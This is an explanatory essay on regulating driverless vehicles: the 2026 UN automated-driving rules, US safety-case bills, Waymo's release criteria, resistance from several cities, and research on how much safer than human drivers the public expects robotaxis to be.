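Countries have negotiated common vehicle rules for decades through a UN forum that works under two treaties. A working group began drafting rules for automated driving in 2019, and the forum approved two nearly identical sets on 24 June 2026. The delegations of Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States supported them, according to Covington (2026).

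Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) goes through the draft in detail. Put in order, a maker's obligations are roughly these:

1. It runs a safety management system that covers the ADS from development to the end of its life, with regular independent audits from inside and outside the company.
2. It defines the operating conditions, including places, road types, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic.
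3. It tests the ADS in simulation, on a track and in real traffic. It must show that the simulator is credible, and the authority can ask for demonstrations or further tests.
4. It puts the results into a safety case, which must show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk.
5. After the vehicle is in service, it monitors performance, investigates safety problems, reports them to the authority and revises its hazard analysis. The vehicle must carry a device that records safety data.

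The rules contain almost no numbers. One requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". No maker could guarantee that over millions of miles, so in practice the safety case has to show that such collisions are rare enough. Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark. The remark appears in *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) from UNECE, the UN body that hosts the forum.

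As in Britain, the general standard is a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance, summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets each maker explain how it applies that standard. A maker can compare its ADS with a model of a good driver, list the behaviours a good driver would show, or combine methods. The guidance doesn't presume that any method is better. Makers can also use data on real drivers if they select and interpret the data properly. A strong crash record measured against a fair human benchmark would therefore count as evidence under the UN rules, but the maker would still have to undergo the audit and the tests.

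The two sets of rules differ mainly in their legal effect:

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Who uses it | Type-approval countries, including EU members, Japan and South Korea | A wider group, including the United States, China and Canada |
| Effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals | A template that each country may turn into its own law |
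| Position in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Adopted, but with no force of its own |

Regulation 185 will take effect on about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The United Nations' formal notice (2026), dated 30 July, gave governments six months to do so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that the rules would take effect about a month after the vote, which was wrong for Regulation 185. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) schedules possible adoption of guidance on interpreting the regulation for March 2027, so the first authorities to judge a safety case under it may have to do so without agreed guidance.

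The new UN regulation extends a method the European Union already uses. The EU's existing type-approval rules for ADS, published on EUR-Lex, cover safety management, traffic scenarios, how simulation results are checked and the data makers must report from vehicles in use. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) predicted that the EU would add the UN regulation to its type-approval law soon after the regulation's adoption. Makers would then need approval under it to sell vehicles at Level 3 or above in the EU.

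The template fits American self-certification less easily, because "free from unreasonable risk" is a judgement, not something a maker can measure for itself. The United States voted for the template, but this means only that it is expected to start a domestic process, and NHTSA explained in January that a country unable to adopt such a regulation gives the forum its reasons in writing (*Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. The safety case may still enter American practice informally through NHTSA's new voluntary guidance, since GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it among the possible chapters.

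### Two American bills

Congress could also require safety cases directly. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, which would forbid companies to sell an ADS, or a vehicle equipped with one, without first developing a safety case. The safety case would have to describe the hardware and software, the operating conditions, the hazard analysis and how the ADS responds to a potential crash. It would also have to explain how the ADS deals with school buses, emergency vehicles and local traffic law, the subjects Waymo's crash rate revealed least about. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to write a standard requiring a safety case for each version of an ADS.

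However, nobody would have to approve the safety case. The maker would write it, set its own criteria for acceptable performance, and give it to NHTSA if the agency asked. The maker would meet the requirement as soon as it finished writing. This self-certification of an argument is weaker than self-certification of brakes, because anyone with a test track can check a stopping distance.

The bill would also stop states from banning the sale or introduction of an ADS whose maker had completed a safety case, though state and local governments would keep some authority. Federal standards could not require manual controls in a vehicle built only for automated driving if its occupants had a way to make it stop safely and let them out.

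The bill would also improve the crash data. Makers would report serious crashes to a national repository and, for five years, report their mileage every quarter. Outsiders need the mileage to calculate crash rates.

The second bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, is a large transport funding bill that includes provisions on driverless trucks. The House transport committee approved it in late May with support from both parties. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, it relies on a manufacturer-led safety case, much as the SELF DRIVE Act does, and would let the federal truck regulator override state laws it finds stricter than its own rules. Covington adds that companies would have to report incidents, and that driverless school buses and trucks carrying hazardous materials would still need a human aboard.

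Neither bill had become law when the Eno Center reviewed them in August. The committee had left the SELF DRIVE Act out of the funding bill, and the center thought Congress was unlikely to pass rules for passenger vehicles in the current session. Any bill not passed by early January 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse.

### How Waymo decides to release software

Waymo has the longest driverless safety record of any American company, but it can't use that record to justify releasing new software, because a new version has no record of its own. Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo described the company's release criteria in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025).

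The criteria include the collision rate Waymo predicts for the new version and the software's performance in staged and simulated conflicts. Others concern equipment faults, cybersecurity, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that get stuck and block the road. Experience from vehicles already in service also counts. Senior staff then weigh the remaining risk and decide whether to approve the release.

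Waymo has the most to gain from approval on crash data alone, yet it treats such data as one input among many when its own reputation is at stake, which is a problem for the data-only view. An advocate could answer that a developer may need all this evidence to build a safe vehicle, while a regulator needs only to see the result. But neither has a crash record for a new version, so the regulator must either let the public test the software or examine the evidence Waymo used.

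Waymo's process doesn't guarantee safety either. Its vehicles drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes using software that had presumably gone through a review of this kind.

### Who checks the maker's argument

Critics of safety cases object first that makers write their own. An engineer who has spent years on an ADS, and whose employer wants to launch it, will more easily think of evidence that it is safe than of ways it could fail, such as when a bus hides oncoming traffic. The usual reply is that nobody else knows the system well enough to write the first draft, so an independent reviewer must try to refute it. The UN regulation provides for such a review before the vehicle goes on sale. The SELF DRIVE Act doesn't, so the objection applies to it almost in full.

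The authority reviewing a safety case must also be competent to judge it. Judging whether a simulator is realistic takes scarce skills, and a developer can pay far more for them than a government can. The UN draft requires approval authorities to have certain competencies, but British officials explained at a January session that this applies only to the authority granting the approval, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). Countries that recognise the approval must rely on that authority's judgement, and a maker could take its safety case to whichever authority it expected to be easiest to satisfy. Shared guidance should narrow the differences between authorities. Britain's separate authorisation step also lets it make a second assessment of how the vehicle would drive on British roads.

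A more serious danger is that paperwork replaces results. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case had been treated as a paperwork exercise because everyone assumed that an aircraft with a long service history was safe. A careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard. Critics can cite the Nimrod as proof that an authority may accept a worthless safety case, but in this instance people were complacent about the safety case because the aircraft had a good record.

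Phil Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who reconstructed the Cruise crash, supports safety cases. He led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, first published in 2020. It lists what a safety case must cover and calls for an independent assessment. Like the UN regulation, it sets no pass mark for driving.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen argue that a low average crash rate isn't enough to define safety. A company must also avoid negligent driving and avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, even if total harm falls. A fleet that halved deaths overall but killed more pedestrians would fail their test, although it would pass a simple data-only one. They have also proposed that the law hold manufacturers to the same duty of care as human drivers, so that an injured person could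 win a case by showing that the car drove negligently, without having to find the fault in its software.

Koopman addresses the paperwork problem by attaching measurements to the claims. UL 4600 calls these measurements safety performance indicators, and each one shows whether a claim still holds once the vehicles are on the road. If Waymo's safety case had claimed in November 2025 that its updated cars stopped for school buses, the next citation in Austin would have been evidence against that claim. Waymo would then have had to fix the software again or keep its cars away from the buses, even if no child had been hurt.

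## Cities and public opinion: how much safety people ask for

By 2026 Waymo could show that its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. New York and Washington still kept driverless taxis off their streets, Massachusetts dropped a plan to legalise them, and San Francisco, which already had many of them, asked Congress for new rules. Most of the objections had little to do with crash rates.

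### New York's lapsed permits and a retracted report

Companies need approval from both the city and the state to test autonomous vehicles in New York City, according to Khalifeh (2026), in *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* Waymo had permits to test with a human at the wheel, but they expired at the end of March 2026. The New Republic reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani let the testing permit lapse. The Bigger Apple's *Four Bad Arguments Against Waymo*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, attributes the city's resistance partly to the mayor's ties with taxi drivers, whose hunger strike he joined in 2021. It adds that state law requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, which rules out driverless testing.

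New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting places such as Buffalo and Albany opt into driverless pilots, for which each company would pay $1 million. She withdrew the plan in February, citing opposition from "stakeholders, including in the legislature", according to *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026). The opponents were labour unions, safety advocates and a drivers' guild backed by Uber. Two Bronx legislators also introduced a bill to ban robotaxis. In September, a group with funding from Waymo began campaigning for robotaxis. At that time, no company had approval to run a driverless service anywhere in the state, and the legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027.

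A Hunter College programme led by Sam Schwartz, a former New York City traffic commissioner, published the report that found Waymo more dangerous than the city's professional drivers. The programme retracted it after Waymo pointed out serious flaws (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). The revised version found that Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire vehicles, and 87% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo has no driverless miles in New York, so the report compares robotaxis in other cities with drivers in New York. Human crash rates vary so much between cities that the percentages are a rough guide at best.

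Schwartz now expects the cars to become "clearly safer" than professional drivers at some point, and he felt completely safe on about a dozen rides in San Francisco. But he asks whether ten competing companies would all keep to the speed limit as Waymo does, and he worries about hackers and about a repeat of Uber's arrival, which flooded the streets with cars and devastated the yellow-cab trade. Bhairavi Desai, who leads the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, asked what would happen to the drivers and their families, which the corrected crash figures don't address.

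Meanwhile, Tesla was driving Cybercabs fitted with steering wheels around Manhattan and Brooklyn, with a person in the driver's seat. Khalifeh reports that the city's transportation department considers this driver assistance, so Tesla needs no permit. New York's rules depend on what a company says it is testing, so the city was stricter with Waymo, which has a far stronger safety record than Tesla.

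### A human in every car: Boston and Minneapolis

In late 2025 Boston's city council was considering a rule requiring a "human safety operator" in every autonomous vehicle, according to Hoodline's *Trauma Surgeon Says Waymo Data Proves Robotaxis Save Lives* (2025). The rule would apply however rarely the vehicles crashed, so no safety record could satisfy it. It would also prevent companies from building a driverless record in Boston that included driving in snow, which Waymo's existing record lacks.

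The larger dispute was at state level. Governor Maura Healey's office had planned to legalise driverless ride services through an economic development bill, but dropped the provision in spring 2026 after meeting labour leaders, including those of the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises the *Boston Globe*'s account, in which Eric Paley, the state's economic development secretary, promised to continue the conversation. *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) reports that unions kept up the pressure in October, when several groups warned a transportation committee of economic and safety risks. At the start of December, Massachusetts still had no law allowing driverless ride services.

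Minneapolis got further than Boston with the same idea. Supporters on its council cited safety and the possible loss of work for Uber and Lyft drivers (MPR News, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*, 2026). Their proposal required companies to pay the monitors at least a minimum wage (Rogelberg, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance, and on October 15 the council failed to override the veto (FOX 9, *Driverless rideshares*, 2026).

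If the monitor is there for safety, the city can set a safety record at which the monitor may leave, but no record is good enough if the purpose is to preserve a job.

### Washington's caps and mileage fee

Washington came closest to a compromise. Councilmember Charles Allen introduced a bill in May 2026 to create permits for driverless services, and his committee heard more than 80 people and organisations over ten hours on July 13. Allen saw an advantage in being a "second mover" that learns from other cities, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. Companies supported the bill but objected to its fleet size limits and per-mile tax. Some disabled witnesses welcomed cars with no driver to refuse a passenger with a guide dog, while others feared that robotaxis would be as inaccessible as ride-hailing without explicit requirements.

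Allen published a revised version in November, which Rogers (2026), in *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, compares with the original:

| | May | November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fee per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Application fee | $1 million | $15,000 |
| Permit fee | $5 million | $750 per vehicle |
| Fleet limit | The city's transport department could raise it | 200 vehicles per operator and 800 in all, unless the council passes a new law |

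The new version gave ride-hail drivers the right to bargain collectively. It also required operators to start adding wheelchair-accessible vehicles by 2032 and to make them 20% of their fleets by 2034. After the city covered its costs, half of the fees would go to public transport. For the first three years, a quarter would go to retraining displaced drivers and a quarter to improving transport for disabled people.

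If 800 cars each drove 1,000 miles a week, roughly what Waymo's did in spring 2026, the mileage fee would raise about $3.1 million a year. Less than $800,000 of that would go to retraining, too little to retrain many of a large city's ride-hail drivers.

A company would have needed 75,000 driverless test miles in the city before applying for a commercial permit, which would have proved little more than California's 50,000 do. The cap would then have slowed the collection of evidence. After about four weeks without an injury crash, a fleet of 200 cars could show that its injury crash rate was no worse than human drivers', but showing the same for serious injuries would take about 70 weeks without one.

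Janeese Lewis George, a councilmember and at that point the presumptive next mayor, had already asked the council to wait. *JLG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026) quotes her October statement that "DC is facing a jobs crisis" and that rushing to legalise the vehicles would be irresponsible. The committee killed the bill on November 12 (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*), so driverless vehicles were still illegal in Washington in December. Rogers thought paid service was unlikely before 2028 even if the bill had passed, so the delay is shorter than it looks.

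### San Francisco's appeal to Congress

San Francisco has the opposite problem, because state agencies decide whether robotaxis may operate there. Mayor Daniel Lurie welcomed Waymo onto car-free Market Street in 2025. On July 28, 2026, he stood outside a fire station with Representative Kevin Mullin to support Mullin's bill on robotaxis and emergency crews. DiFeliciantonio (2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*) calls this a notable step for a mayor who had promoted Waymo's growth as good for the city's economy and image.

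The blackout stalls were followed by gridlock on the Fourth of July, when many Waymos sat idle in heavy traffic. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes cars that stalled, ran out of battery and needed towing. Mullin's bill would require standard procedures for emergency crews, a 24-hour hotline and a way for officials to close an area to driverless cars digitally, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Waymo supported the bill, and the city's fire chief said many of the measures were already in place locally. Like the two bills on safety cases, the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

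San Francisco wanted conditions even though it is where Waymo's injury rate compares best with that of human drivers. Lurie wasn't disputing Waymo's crash record or asking for a ban.

### Which objections data could answer

| Objection | Raised by | What could answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo crashes more than professional drivers | The first Hunter College report | Crash data, and the revised report now points the other way |
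| Other companies may drive worse | Schwartz | Each company's own safety record |
| Cars block streets and emergency crews | San Francisco's officials | Counts of blockages and delays |
| Traffic grows and public transport loses riders | *Regulating Robotaxis* | Miles with and without passengers, and transit ridership |
| Disabled people get poor service | Witnesses in Washington | Waiting times and refused rides |
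| Drivers lose their living | Unions, Lewis George | Data can estimate the loss, but not say whether to accept it |
| The wrong government is deciding | Cities, states and companies | Law and politics |

Doubts about the crash data are now fairly narrow, and more driving can settle them. Philip Koopman told The New Republic that Waymo has driven most of its miles in relatively easy conditions, and that outages and poor phone coverage could cause trouble elsewhere. A Waymo car was swept onto a flooded road in San Antonio.

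The law review article *Regulating Robotaxis* covers harms that crash data leave out. Cheaper travel could produce more traffic and sprawl. Disabled passengers who need help boarding could lose out if robotaxis replaced a bus service, because public transport has stricter accessibility rules. Sensors could record people walking down the street, and one company could come to dominate local travel. *Regulating Robotaxis* still gives the vehicles a qualified welcome, and recommends measures such as congestion charges, mileage taxes and limits on the use of sensor data.

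The article also warns against rules that distort people's choice of transport, and Washington's fee illustrates the risk. If a city taxes robotaxi miles more heavily than other car miles, it may raise money for drivers and buses but push some passengers back into cars that crash more often. Charging every car on a crowded street would address congestion without this effect. But most households own a car and would resist such a charge, according to the article, while a few fleet owners are easier to regulate.

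Who has the right to decide is a separate question from how much safety people want. New York City can refuse a test permit, while San Francisco has to lobby other governments. Jackie Fielder, a San Francisco supervisor, raised a related objection after a Waymo killed a well-known neighbourhood cat. She said a human driver can be held accountable, but "here, there is no one to hold accountable". A better crash record doesn't resolve her objection, but a law could, as Britain's does by making a named company responsible for how the vehicle drives.

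### What the surveys ask

The American Automobile Association (AAA) asks drivers each year how they feel about riding in a self-driving vehicle. In early 2025, 61% said they would be afraid, 13% said they would trust it and the rest were unsure. A year earlier, 66% were afraid and 9% were trusting. The survey measures how people feel about being passengers, which can differ from their views on regulation. Someone who is afraid to ride in a robotaxi might still think the city should allow it, and someone who is happy to ride might still want rules for how it behaves around fire engines.

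The Pew Research Center asked something closer to the licensing question in November 2021, before Waymo had driven most of its driverless miles. In that survey, 44% of American adults said widespread use of driverless passenger vehicles would be a bad idea for society, and 26% said it would be a good one. Nearly nine in ten wanted the vehicles tested to a higher standard than other vehicles. About seven in ten would find them more acceptable if someone in the driver's seat could take over in an emergency, which is similar to what Boston and Minneapolis proposed.

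People respond more favorably when polls ask about the vehicles' benefits. The Bigger Apple cites a 2025 poll commissioned by the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. In that poll, 71% of New Yorkers thought the vehicles would particularly benefit elderly and disabled people, and a majority supported more testing and availability in the city. None of these surveys told people how Waymo's crash rate compares with that of human drivers and then asked whether Waymo's rate was good enough.

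### Experiments on how safe is safe enough

Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, tried to measure the standard people apply. They gave 499 respondents scenarios with different levels of traffic risk, and asked whether the risk was acceptable. Some people judged self-driving vehicles and others judged human-driven ones, so nobody was comparing the two directly. The researchers then fitted a curve for each kind of vehicle, of the form

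share who accept the risk = a − b × log(f)

where f is how often the harm occurs, and a and b are numbers estimated from the answers. To find how much safer the machine has to be, one picks a level of acceptance and compares the values of f at which the two curves reach it. For people to tolerate them, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. For half of the respondents to find the risk broadly acceptable, it had to be about 100 times lower than the present traffic risk.

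In the notation used earlier for data-only licensing, those results put k at either 0.2 to 0.25 or about 0.01. Waymo's injury-crash rate is between a fifth and a sixth of the human rate, so it already meets the first standard for injuries. It is far from meeting the second, and no company could soon drive enough miles to show that it had cut deaths a hundredfold. But people who demand a hundredfold improvement in a questionnaire give up nothing by asking for it, and they accept the existing risk every time they get into a car.

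One explanation is that people compare driverless vehicles with themselves. In *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, Michael Nees (2019) surveyed American drivers online and found that most rated themselves safer than average. Most also wanted a self-driving vehicle to be safer than they believed they were before they would ride in it, buy it or allow it on public roads.

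Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan tested the idea further in three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants, reported in *How safe is safe enough?* (2021). They attributed the very high safety demands to this belief in one's own driving and to algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a machine's decisions even when it does better than a person. Both were hard to change. The researchers concluded that advocates may be wrong to emphasize safety so much, since doing so prompts the comparison that consumers find least convincing.

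The belief is partly right, because a few bad drivers raise the average crash rate. Suppose everyone drives the same distance and a tenth of drivers cause half of all crashes. The other nine-tenths then crash at 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56%, of the average rate. A car that is 30% safer than average would be more dangerous than nearly all of them, so a careful driver would be right to refuse to ride in it. But pedestrians encounter every driver, including the drunk ones, so the average is the right comparison for them. A car could therefore be safe enough to allow on the road before it is safe enough for most drivers to want to ride in it.

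Other experiments looked at how people react to a crash. *Machines versus humans* (Peng Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports five, with 1,267 participants in total. People judged a crash to be more severe when it involved a self-driving vehicle, even if another party had caused it, and the researchers traced this partly to negative feelings people already had about the technology. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 5,128 participants, on crashes in which the automated vehicle was not at fault. People were more inclined to imagine what the automated vehicle might have done differently, and so held its maker more liable than they would a human driver in the same position. Other drivers seem to have caused both of the fatal crashes that Zipper and Piper discuss, so Waymo may get more blame for them than the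 facts support.

### What riding in one changes

People tend to become more positive after a ride. *Public attitude toward self-driving vehicles on public roads* (2020), by Peng Liu and Zhigang Xu, found that direct experience won over people who had been ambivalent. Schwartz, one of New York's leading sceptics, praised how the cars handled traffic after a trip to San Francisco. Surveys of paying customers probably exaggerate the effect, because people who fear robotaxis are unlikely to order one.

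Passengers learn almost nothing about rare faults from a comfortable ride in a robotaxi, just as in an automatic elevator. In San Francisco, where anyone can easily try a robotaxi, some residents began to view them less favorably after the traffic jams, DiFeliciantonio reports.

### Lives, jobs and consent

Advocates say these demands lead to more deaths. According to Hoodline, Jonathan Slotkin calculated that about 10,000 fewer people would die each year if 27% of American driving were as safe as Waymo's. Even if deaths fall as much as serious injuries, a reduction that large is a long way off. The country had fewer than 4,000 robotaxis in spring 2026 and 285 million registered vehicles. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, told The New Republic that the scale was tiny compared with what it would take to bring down traffic deaths.

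For a single city, the harm from refusing driverless cars is smaller but easier to estimate. If Washington's 800 cars replaced human-driven miles and matched Waymo's record elsewhere, they would prevent about 130 injury crashes a year, eight of them serious. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about one death every two years over the same distance, so even a perfect fleet could prevent no more than that. The injuries alone make delay substantially harmful, and the people who would suffer them have no union to represent them.

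Advocates argue that a city can help drivers whose jobs are at risk without keeping its roads more dangerous. The Bigger Apple accepts that New York's roughly 180,000 licensed for-hire drivers have a real grievance, and suggests issuing robotaxi licences gradually and using the fees for retraining. This is a better answer than telling drivers that progress is inevitable. But Washington's bill offered a slow start, a retraining fund and bargaining rights, and it still failed in committee. Drivers who expect to lose their living have little reason to accept a share of a small fund, and the council was not obliged to treat crash prevention as its only aim.

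Critics also object that the people most exposed to the vehicles never chose the risk. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, Chauncey Starr (1969) estimated that the public accepts risks roughly 1,000 times greater from activities people choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. Pedestrians don't choose robotaxis, so on this view they may ask for more than a good average safety record.

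But pedestrians don't choose human drivers either. If a robotaxi hits fewer of them, a city that bans it leaves them with the larger of two risks they didn't choose. Lack of consent is therefore a weak reason to refuse a car with Waymo's record, but a much better reason to attach conditions. Children getting off a school bus, or a patient waiting for an ambulance, can reasonably ask for a rule that protects them in particular, however safe the cars are on average.
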